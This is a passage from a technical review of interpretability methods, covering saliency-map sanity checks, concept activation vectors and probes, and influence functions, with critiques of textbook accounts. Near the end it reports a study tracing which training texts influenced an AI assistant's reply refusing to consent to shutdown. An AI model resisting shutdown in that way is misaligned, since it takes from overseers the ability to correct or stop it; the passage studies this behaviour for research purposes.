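Molnar correctly names the two methods that passed and the two that failed. He also lists integrated gradients and gradient × input among the methods tested, but does not give their results or mention that these depend on whether the map distinguishes positive from negative attributions.

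Bau writes that gradient-based maps of a scrambled network are nearly indistinguishable from those of an accurate one, and that only Grad-CAM's maps change. This is right for Guided Backpropagation and partly right for how integrated gradients maps look, but wrong for the plain gradient. The error could lead students to reject the one gradient map that is a true derivative.

Sankaran's account is the most accurate of these, covering the passes, the failures and the difference between signs and magnitudes. In a worked example, Sankaran computes integrated gradients for a photograph of a cockatoo and scrambles the network step by step. The rank correlation with the original map drops to 0.55 after the first step and is still 0.51 after the last. Sankaran correctly interprets the drop as a change in the explanation, but the code compares absolute values, so some of the remaining correlation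 probably comes from the photograph.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also distinguishes the plain gradient from Guided Backpropagation. The review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) correctly reports that only two of the methods fully passed the checks. *Saliency mapping*, a chapter of Thampi's book from Manning, says it will show readers how to perform the checks.

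### What a pass is worth

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the randomisation test a necessary condition, but it is not a sufficient one. A program that turned a network's weights into meaningless coloured dots would pass, because randomising the weights would change the dots.

A method can also fail the randomization test because of the image used. If a photograph contains a single object, a good map of a trained network and a bad map of a random one may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one. Guided Backpropagation maps therefore contain some information about the model, but their sharp outlines are still poor evidence of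 what the network uses, since they remained after every layer was scrambled in the original tests.

Researchers still use the tests, with more reservations than in 2018. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists weight randomisation as a measure of fidelity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a "complementary diagnostic tool" because of published criticism of scrambling weights from the output downwards. In its experiments, SplitLRP maps hardly changed under randomisation, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures.

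*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) includes the test because its maps can look like the output of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet images, the maps of trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.28, and the regions they selected overlapped by 4%. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scrambles ten layers chosen at random and scores the change in the maps as one minus the absolute correlation. It also shuffles the pixels of the test images, which should change the maps.

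### Shifting and disturbing the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added the same shift to every image and adjusted the biases in the network's first layer to cancel it. This changed how the images encode brightness but left every prediction the same. In a one-pixel example, network 1 computes 2x and network 2 computes 2(x + 1). The second encoding subtracts 1 from each pixel value, so black changes from 0 to −1 and a value of 0.5 becomes −0.5, for which both networks output 1.

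| | Network 1, x = 0.5 | Network 2, x = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1 | 1 |

Kindermans and colleagues found this pattern with handwritten digits. Guided Backpropagation was also unaffected, and SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it was averaging. The black baseline also fails when the shift differs between pixels. By adding a faint drawing of a cat to every image, the researchers made a cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

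This is a weakness of fixed baselines more than of integrated gradients. If the analyst shifts the baseline together with the data, the scores stay the same. But analysts can easily forget to do this, because a baseline of zeros means black in one encoding and white or grey in another.

Molnar gets this study partly wrong. He lists the methods as DeepLIFT, the plain gradient and integrated gradients, but the study used Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes relevance scores back through the layers, instead of DeepLIFT. He also says that the explanations changed, but the plain gradient stayed the same, as follows from his own remark that both networks have the same gradient.

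Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for tiny changes to an image that would alter its saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. In one example, the maps from the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all went from highlighting a truck to highlighting a cloud above it. Even randomly shifting each pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels, across 512 ImageNet images, left an average overlap of less than 30% between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

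The model max(x₁, x₂) shows how a small change in the input can move all the credit from one feature to another. At (1.00, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), and at (0.99, 1.00) it is (0, 1), although the output is 1.00 both times. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients also gives all the credit to the larger input, whereas baseline Shapley would give each input about 0.5 in both cases. A deep network has many points where the gradient switches like this, and a photograph has thousands of pixels that can be changed slightly to cross them.

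Ghorbani and colleagues stress that each map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at its own input. The same defence applies when LIME gives different explanations for neighbouring inputs. But a doctor choosing where to take a biopsy has little use for a map that would be quite different if the scan had slightly more noise.

### Scoring the maps

Researchers also try to measure a map's quality directly, often by deleting pixels in order of importance and tracking how quickly the class score falls. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested this method on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using four saliency methods and an edge detector that does not use the network.

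Gradient × input ranked first when Tomsett and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with the average colour, but SHAP ranked first when they used random colours. Deleting the least important pixels first reversed the order and put the edge detector among the best, although this test should favour the same methods as deleting the most important first. Rankings also varied from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking every time and 0 means chance, the highest agreement was 0.48, below the 0.65 commonly required of a reliable measure. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one task, so they present this as proof only that such scores can be unreliable.

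Tomsett and colleagues were inspired by Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests, and they criticise the scores. Molnar mistakenly describes their work as criticism of Adebayo and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws the more accurate lesson, which is to use several measures and report where they disagree.

Molnar ends by calling the situation "very unsatisfactory" and asks researchers to study evaluation instead of inventing more saliency methods. This is a reasonable request, but his misreading makes the randomisation tests seem less trustworthy than they are. Experimenters can also partly address his complaint that there is no ground truth by planting a cue and checking whether the maps highlight it.

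*When Explanations Lie*, a 2026 teaching notebook on medical imaging, does this with chest X-rays. Its network learns from images with a bright square in one corner if the patient has pneumonia and in the opposite corner if not. Accuracy is 100% on marked test images and 67% on unmarked ones, so the network clearly relies on the squares. For one pneumonia image, the notebook measures how much of each map falls on the square, and how fast the predicted probability drops as pixels are deleted in order of importance:

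| Method | Share of the map on the square | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 100% | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 57% | 0.86 |
| SmoothGrad | 27% | 0.89 |
| Plain gradient | 26% | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 2% | 0.78 |

The square covers 1.6% of the image, so Grad-CAM did little better than a map spread evenly over all pixels. Its grid is too coarse for such a small cue. Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, yet it would not have revealed this flaw. It also has the second-best deletion score, an example of the problem Tomsett and colleagues found.

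This example uses only one image and one small network, and the occlusion method benefited from a grey patch exactly the size of the marker. Still, an analyst who suspects a particular cue can test it by covering it. In the notebook, covering both corners with grey lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia from almost 100% to 40%.

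## Concept activation vectors and probing

An analyst can cover a mark in the corner of an X-ray to see whether a network relies on it, but this does not work for a property like "striped", which has no fixed place in the image. Saliency maps show where a network is sensitive but not which property of that region matters. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed that users define such a property, or concept, by giving examples of it. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), finds a direction in the network's activations that matches the examples, then measures whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class.

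### From photographs to a score

To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" class, an analyst would:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 images per concept.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
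4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, v.
5. For each zebra photograph x, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v, where a(x) is the layer's activations and h turns them into the zebra score.
6. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. This is the TCAV score.
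7. Repeat with other random photographs and test whether the scores differ from chance.

For a layer with two units and v = (0.6, 0.8), four zebra photographs might give:

| Gradient of the zebra score | Calculation | Sensitivity S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 | 0.2 |
| (0, −1) | 0 − 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 | 0.4 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on their signs, not their sizes. The average sensitivity here is only 0.1. If the third gradient were (0, −100), the average would be −19.7, but the score would still be 0.75. Kim and colleagues mention that an analyst could use a measure that accounts for magnitude.

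The problem is worst at the last hidden layer, because most classifiers compute their class scores from it with a linear formula. The gradient is then the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1 if that gradient points even slightly towards v and 0 otherwise. A randomly chosen v would score 1 half the time.

The test in the last step is meant to rule out such accidents. Kim and colleagues typically trained 500 vectors, each with different random photographs, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. In their experiments, the test removed a "dotted" vector that had scored high for zebras at one layer. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores with those of vectors trained only on random images instead of with 0.5.

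A statistically significant result can still be small. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is about 4.5 standard errors above the chance level of 0.5. The test also changes only the random photographs between runs. If all the striped photographs were taken outdoors, every run could produce a vector that mixes stripes with sunlight, and the scores would still be consistent.

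### Checking TCAV against a known answer

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each. They trained four networks, varying how often the caption was wrong, and then tested them on images without captions. A network that had relied on the captions should do badly on this test.

All four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption to recognise cabs, and TCAV gave the picture a high score. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture when more of the captions were wrong, and the TCAV score for the picture rose too. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

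This is good evidence for TCAV, although it comes from a few classes and a very simple cue. The known answer came from deleting the captions, which is a more direct test than TCAV when a cue is easy to delete. TCAV is more useful when deletion is hard, as with the concept "female", which TCAV showed was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used image classifier.

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. Aneurysms had a fairly high score for grade 1, although doctors associate them with a higher grade, and the model often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give aneurysms less weight for grade 1. The explanation fits the errors, but editing the aneurysms out of some images would test it more strongly.

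### Probes and control tasks

The classifier in step 3 is a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear probes on each layer of image networks to see how well they could predict an image's class. Kim and colleagues trained probes to predict concepts instead. Probes for colours were accurate at every layer, while probes for objects became more accurate in later layers.

A probe's accuracy is evidence only if measured on new examples. With 60 photographs and a layer of 60 or more units, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones.

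Testing a probe on new sentences may not reveal memorisation, because words repeat. A probe for parts of speech can memorise that "dog" is a noun and label it correctly in sentences it has never seen. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label and kept that label the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

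Suppose one probe reaches 96% on parts of speech and 91% on the control task, and a simpler probe reaches 94% and 66%. Their selectivities are 5 and 28 percentage points. The simpler probe is less accurate but gives better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech, because it is much worse at memorising.

### Encoding, use and control

Even a highly selective probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Students often confuse three claims: the activations contain the information, the model uses it, and changing it changes the model's behaviour. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* introduces TCAV as a way to ask whether a concept "mattered", without making clear which of these claims it means.

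A small example separates them. Suppose a layer has two units. The second, a₂, is 1 for striped photographs and 0 for others, and the first, a₁, carries unrelated information. The concept vector is (0, 1). The table shows four ways a model could compute its zebra score, and what each method finds for a striped photograph:

| Zebra score | Probe accuracy | Sensitivity S(x) | Effect of setting a₂ to 0 | Effect of setting a₂ to 10 |
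|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁ + a₂ | 100% | 1 | −1 | +9 |
| a₁ + min(1, 5a₂) | 100% | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| a₁ + max(0, a₂ − 5) | 100% | 0 | 0 | +5 |

The probe gives the same result for all four models, so it supports only the claim that the information is present. Removing the stripes lowers the zebra score for the second and third models, so these two models use the stripes.

TCAV detects this use in the second model but misses it in the third, where the effect of stripes is saturated, as in the earlier example of a vanishing gradient. A non-zero sensitivity is evidence that the output responds to small changes along the vector. This supports the claim that the model uses the concept, but only if the vector represents that concept and the photographs vary along it.

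The fourth model never uses the stripes on real photographs, where a₂ is at most 1, but setting a₂ to 10 raises the zebra score. Researchers often add a vector to a language model's activations to steer its output. If the output changes, they have shown that the vector can control the model, but not that the model normally uses it. To test whether the model uses it, they should replace the activation with a value that occurs on real inputs, as in activation patching.

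Removing information can also fail to show that a model uses it. Suppose two units both carry the concept and the score is min(1, a₂ + a₃). Setting either one to 0 has no effect on the score for a striped photograph, although setting both to 0 does. An intervention gives the most direct evidence about behaviour, but only for the particular change the experimenter made.

The online post *making linear probes interpretable* turns a probe into a steering vector. The probe uses 82 of about 16,000 features from a sparse autoencoder and has a validation accuracy of 88.5%. That accuracy is evidence that the information is present in the model, but showing that the vector controls the model's behaviour would require adding it and observing the effect.

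### Layers, related concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues studied what else a concept vector might represent. They built Elements, a set of artificial images in which they controlled the colour, shape, texture and position of every object, so they knew which concepts defined each class.

Their first finding is that TCAV scores can depend on the layer. In a network trained on Elements, the "cross" concept appeared to favour the class "solid red squares" at one layer and to count against it at the next. Probes for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, so poor probes did not cause the reversal. In ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, stripes appeared to favour the classes "tiger" and "leopard" only at a late layer.

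Such disagreement was common but not typical. Nicolson and colleagues scored each concept-class pair from 0, when the layers split evenly on the direction of the concept's effect, to 1, when they all agreed. For Elements, the average score was 0.84, and 23% of scores were 0.5 or less. For ImageNet, the average was 0.87, and 14% were 0.5 or less.

They also proved that two vectors in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with every step along the first vector. If the computation is a², for example, adding 1 to a raises the result by 3 when a = 1 and by 5 when a = 2, so no single vector in the second layer can match both changes. Two layers may therefore give different answers without either being wrong, and an analyst should test several layers before describing the whole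 model.

The second finding is about entanglement, where one vector represents several concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on images in which colours and shapes were unrelated, and another on images in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", "red" had a high TCAV score only in the second network. That network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever their colour, so they attribute the high score to the overlap between the "red" and "triangle" vectors.

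Their explanation is plausible, but perfect accuracy shows only that the network does not need red. Red was a reliable sign of a triangle in the second network's training data, so the network could have learned to use it as extra evidence. Recolouring a striped triangle and measuring the change in the class score would help show whether it did.

Vectors for colours that cannot occur together also tended to point in partly opposite directions, so the "red" vector partly represented "not blue" and "not green". A simple way to check what a vector represents is to sort other images by their similarity to it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector had picked up suits or ties.

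Third, a vector can encode position. If the example photographs have stripes only on the left, the vector may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues used this deliberately with a class defined as striped triangles on the left. Vectors for left-hand stripes scored high, while scores for right-hand stripes often did not differ from chance. They recommend plotting the size of the vector's components for each region of the image to reveal any accidental dependence on position.

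They also tried to apply TCAV to a skin cancer classifier. With random images as the comparison set, probes for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised this to 60–75%, compared with 80–90% for distractions such as a ruler in the picture. An analyst should check these accuracies before interpreting any TCAV score, because a vector from a probe that is barely more accurate than guessing may not represent the concept.

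### When an accurate classifier gives the wrong direction

An accurate probe can also produce a wrong concept vector. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating Neural Space* that a classifier's weights are chosen to separate two groups, not to find how the concept changes the activations. The weights also depend on variation unrelated to the concept, because a good classifier gives less weight to noisy units.

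Suppose a concept adds (1, 1) to the activations (a₁, a₂), and the model's output is a₁ − a₂. The concept raises both units equally, so it has no effect on the output. Now suppose unrelated variation has variance 2 in the first unit and 1 in the second. The best linear classifier divides each unit's shift by that unit's variance, which gives the direction (0.5, 1). The gradient is (1, −1), so the sensitivity is negative for every image and the TCAV score is 0. If the two variances are swapped, the direction is (1, 0.5) and the score is 1.

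Both scores are wrong. Both would still pass the significance test, because new random photographs from the same source have the same variances. Pahde and colleagues ran a similar two-dimensional experiment and found that the sensitivity from a standard classifier depended on the direction of the noise.

Their alternative, the pattern-based concept vector, is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the example, this gives (1, 1), which has the correct sensitivity of 0. To test it on real networks, they made pairs of images that differed only in an artificial concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. The difference in activations within each pair gave the true direction. The pattern-based vector was closer to the true direction than the classifier's vector in all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, on three data sets, although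 the classifier was better at separating the groups.

They also used the vectors to change a model's behaviour. They trained VGG16 on data where timestamps appeared only on melanoma images, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its sensitivity to the concept vector. When every test image had a timestamp, accuracy was 28% without the penalty, 37% with the best of four classifier-based vectors and 69% with the pattern-based one. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 82% to 80%.

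The gain was much smaller for a vision transformer, which is closer in design to a language model. Its accuracy on images with timestamps was 67% without the penalty, 72% with a logistic regression vector and 73% with the pattern-based vector.

Pahde and colleagues still recommend a classifier for detecting whether a concept is present. The difference in averages is the better default for measuring or changing a model's response, but it does not separate entangled concepts. If the striped photographs are also sunnier than the others, the difference will include sunlight.

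### The vector as a random variable

A different set of photographs gives a different concept vector. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the vector as a random variable and work out its distribution. For the difference in averages,

mean = μ_c − μ_r, covariance = Σ_c/n + Σ_r/N,

where μ_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of the activations for n concept examples, and μ_r and Σ_r are those for N comparison examples.

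When the vector is computed from means, the choice of comparison set can change the sign of the sensitivity. If striped photographs have average activations of (1, 1) and the comparison photographs average (0, 0), the vector is (1, 1). If the comparison photographs average (0, 2) instead, the vector is (1, −1). For an image with gradient (0, 1), the first vector gives a positive sensitivity and the second a negative one.

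To show the worst case, Schnoor and colleagues manipulated a concept vector to push the sensitivities of chosen classes towards the signs they wanted. They leave a general study of robustness to future work.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, asked how many random examples are enough. They proved, under mild assumptions, that for logistic regression with a fixed set of concept examples, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The variance of each image's sensitivity falls at the same rate. Experiments with a ResNet agreed with the theory.

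The TCAV score may not become steadier in the same way, because it depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. In the first worked example, the photograph with gradient (−1, 1) had a sensitivity of 0.2. Rotating v by just over 8 degrees towards the first axis makes that sensitivity negative and lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.5. If a photograph's sensitivity approaches exactly 0 as N grows, it can remain about equally likely to be positive or negative, however many random examples the analyst adds.

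Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend averaging the score over several runs with a modest number of random examples. An analyst who needs the vector itself, for example to steer a model, should use more examples per run.

Neither remedy addresses the choice of concept examples. In the covariance formula, the term Σ_c/n does not shrink as N grows. With 50 concept photographs and equal covariances, increasing the number of random photographs from 50 to 5,000 cuts the total variance only by about half. To reduce it much further, the analyst would have to collect more photographs of stripes.

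### How well the textbooks prepare readers to use probes

Li, of the University of California, Davis, wrote the chapter on concepts in Molnar's book. The chapter explains clearly how to build a concept vector and why to repeat the process with different random images. It also warns that poor data can make the explanation misleading, and that abstract concepts such as "happiness" need more examples.

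The version from before the 2025 edition reverses the sign rule by stating that the sensitivity is positive when the angle between the gradient and the concept vector v is more than 90 degrees. In the worked example, the gradient (1, 0) is 53 degrees from v and gives a sensitivity of 0.6, while (0, −1) is 143 degrees from v and gives −0.8.

Li also skips the Bonferroni correction, which makes a significance test stricter when there are several hypotheses. Li's reason is that the example has only a few random data sets, but the correction depends on the number of hypotheses, which Li has just said is the number of concepts. The example tests three concepts, so the threshold should be 0.05/3, or about 0.017.

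A more serious problem is that Li interprets a score of 0.8 to mean that stripes positively influence 80% of "zebra" predictions. Kim and colleagues use similar wording, but the score describes the effect of a small hypothetical step toward the concept, not the contribution of the stripes already in the picture. Li also suggests that if a zebra classifier is more sensitive to "dotted" than to "striped", the training data may be unbalanced and need more striped zebras. Before changing the data, an analyst should check whether the "dotted" vector is entangled with other concepts.

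The chapter cites Alain and Bengio's work on probes only to support the point that concepts are easier to separate in deeper layers. It does not cover control tasks or the difference between information a model encodes and information it uses, which are the main things a reader needs to know to interpret a probe.

Packt's *Understanding TCAV intuitively* presents TCAV as a way to explain a model's internal state with "human-friendly concepts". The exercise after it, *Exploring the practical applications of TCAV*, uses pre-trained image classifiers and is based on the official TCAV notebook. The exercise is useful practice in running the software, but applying TCAV to a language model involves new choices, such as which word's activations to use. Captum's *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for an open-source explanation library, is a better starting point for language models because it applies the method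 to text.

For probing, Molnar's *Introduction* is only partly right that the basics equip readers to judge new papers. Li's chapter would help a reader follow how researchers find a direction in a language model, but not judge what the researchers can conclude from it.

A probe for false statements could reach high accuracy by detecting the word "not" if most false examples contain it. Testing the probe on true statements with "not" and false ones without it would expose this. If the probe passes, the researcher still has to change the activations along the probe's direction, within their normal range, to find out whether the model's answers depend on that direction.

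## Influence functions and training-data attribution

A probe that detects the word "not" instead of false statements learned to do so from its training examples. A model can pick up flaws in the same way, but the methods described so far explain a model after training and do not show which examples shaped it. Training-data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if its training data changed. Influence functions are the best-known way to make that estimate without retraining.

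### Deleting one example at a time

The direct approach is to delete an example, retrain the model and compare. In *Influential Instances*, Molnar does this for a random forest that predicts a penguin's sex from its body measurements. He trains it once on all 222 penguins, then 222 more times with a different penguin left out each time. His measure of influence is the average change in the predicted probability,

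Influence(i) = (1/n) Σₖ |ŷₖ − ŷₖ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾|,

where ŷₖ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the prediction for penguin k by the forest that never saw penguin i. The most influential penguin scores about 0.012, so leaving it out moves the probabilities by 1.2 percentage points on average. A list of influential rows is hard to interpret, so Molnar fits a small decision tree to the influence scores. It shows that penguins with deep bills mattered most.

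Retraining a random forest on the same data with a different random seed also changes it slightly. Molnar does not report the size of that change, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.012 is large. Training a few more forests on all 222 penguins with different seeds would show how much the seed alone matters.

Statisticians have long used similar measures for linear regression. DFBETA is the change in the coefficients when a training example is deleted, and Cook's distance is a scaled sum of the squared changes in the predictions. Molnar writes that both require repeated retraining, but ordinary linear regression has exact formulas that need only one fit. Most other models have no such formula. Molnar calculates that retraining after each deletion would take almost three years for a model that takes a day to train on 1,000 examples.

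Other methods also explain with examples. Prototypes are rows that represent the data well, and the method MMD-critic adds "criticisms", which are rows that the prototypes represent badly. Both can describe a data set without a model. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would change the prediction in a chosen way. For example, model A would price flat 4 at 300 instead of 400 if its area were 75 m². Unlike a deletion, which changes the model, a counterfactual changes only the input.

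### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from robust statistics. Instead of deleting example z, they give its loss L a small extra weight ε and follow the best parameters as ε changes:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

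Differentiating this equation with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Here θ̂ stands for the trained parameters, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes its curvature. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n:

θ without z ≈ θ̂ + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

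By the chain rule, the loss on a test example then changes by about

(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A positive result means that deleting z would raise the test loss, so z was helpful.

The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so that H has an inverse and there is only one minimum. It also assumes that training reached that minimum and that a deletion is small enough for a linear approximation.

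Molnar suggests reading the product as the similarity the model has learned between the training and test examples. This can differ from the similarity a person would see. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that many training images of a 7 made the model worse at recognising a particular test 7.

### A check by hand

Suppose someone estimates a mean from the numbers 1, 2 and 9 by minimising the average of (θ − z)². The estimate is 4 and the Hessian is 2. The gradient for the 9 is 2 × (4 − 9) = −10, so the influence-function approximation of the estimate without the 9 is 4 + (1/3) × (1/2) × (−10) ≈ 2.33. Refitting without the 9 gives 1.5.

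| Number dropped | Predicted estimate | True estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 2.33 | 1.5 |

The formula ranks the three numbers correctly but underestimates every change by a third. Dropping z moves the mean by (θ̂ − z)/(n − 1), but the formula gives (θ̂ − z)/n because H still includes the dropped number's curvature. Without that number, the loss is flatter and the estimate moves further. With 1,000 numbers, the error would be 0.1%. In linear regression, the error varies between rows and is largest for rows with unusual feature values, which are often the ones an analyst most wants to find.

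The approximation can be worse for the test loss. For a test value of 2, the current loss is (4 − 2)² = 4. The formula predicts that dropping the 9 will lower the loss by 6.67, to −2.67, which is impossible for a squared loss. The true new loss is 0.25. Putting the approximate estimate of 2.33 into the loss gives 0.11, which is much closer.

The example also reveals a sign error in *Influential Instances*. Molnar's formula for the parameters after a deletion is correct, but he describes it in words as the original parameters minus the scaled gradient, "because we want to decrease the loss". That would give 4 − (−1.67) = 5.67 here, moving the mean toward the deleted 9. His description fits adding a second 9, which would actually move the mean to 5.25. The error does not affect a ranking by size of influence, but it would make a student mistake harmful examples for helpful ones.

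### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided storing the full Hessian by using an algorithm that needs only its products with vectors. Their estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a logistic regression on handwritten digits, and they also reported good results for a small convolutional network.

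Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a wider range of networks. On a small data set of iris flowers, where they could compute the Hessian exactly, the rank correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 for one trained without it. For one hard-to-classify digit, the correlation was 0.87 with a small convolutional network but 0.22 with the much deeper ResNet-50.

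The accuracy of the estimates also varied with the training images and the data set. With the small network, the estimates were good for the most influential training images but much worse for images with low influence scores. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, several deep networks had correlations above 0.6, some of them trained without weight decay.

On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15, but the comparison was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes through the full training set, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change of that size can hide the effect of removing one image from 1.2 million. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues wrote that the cause of the fragility was still unclear, and re-examined how researchers validate the estimates.

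Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts:

- **Warm start:** the formula starts from the trained weights, but full retraining starts from the initial ones and may reach a different minimum.
- **Proximity:** software adds a damping term λ to make the Hessian invertible, which keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
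- **Non-convergence:** training usually stops before the minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- **Linearisation:** the formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- **Solver error:** software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three caused most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues therefore proposed that the formula approximates something other than retraining, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ stands for the weights when training stopped, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

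(1/n) Σᵢ D(f_θ(xᵢ), f_θˢ(xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data, the second pushes the model to do worse on z, and the third penalises changes to the weights.

For example, suppose a model is trained to fit the mean of 1, 2 and 9, which is 4, but training stops at 3. Deleting the data point 1 and training to the end gives 5.5, a rise of 2.5, but finishing the training without deleting anything would already give a rise of 1. With squared loss, D is (θ − 3)², and without damping the PBRF is 4, a rise of 1. The influence function estimates a rise of 0.67.

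Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with each target on handwritten digits, using 20 random deletions per network:

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" concludes that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining without an example, and so are not fragile. This is a good defence for someone looking for mislabelled examples, who needs only a useful list of rows to check, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether a model would have behaved differently without a certain document, because that depends on the effect of retraining.

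### Scaling to large language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which always has an inverse once damping is added, and approximated that matrix with EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its matrix from two smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means inverting two matrices with a million entries each instead of one with a trillion.

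One query that Grosse and colleagues studied was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared short phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were about unrelated subjects. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The researchers also found that influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that typical outputs do not come from memorising a handful of them. But a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the query.

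Grosse and colleagues conclude that role-playing of this kind comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. The passages make that plausible, but a model that planned could also draw on stories about survival. The evidence is also limited because a fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply, while the influence scores are for a model without fine-tuning. The search covered only a fraction of the training text, and the scores cover only some of each model's layers. They checked their estimates against the PBRF, not against retraining, and they acknowledge most of these limits.

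### Tests against retraining

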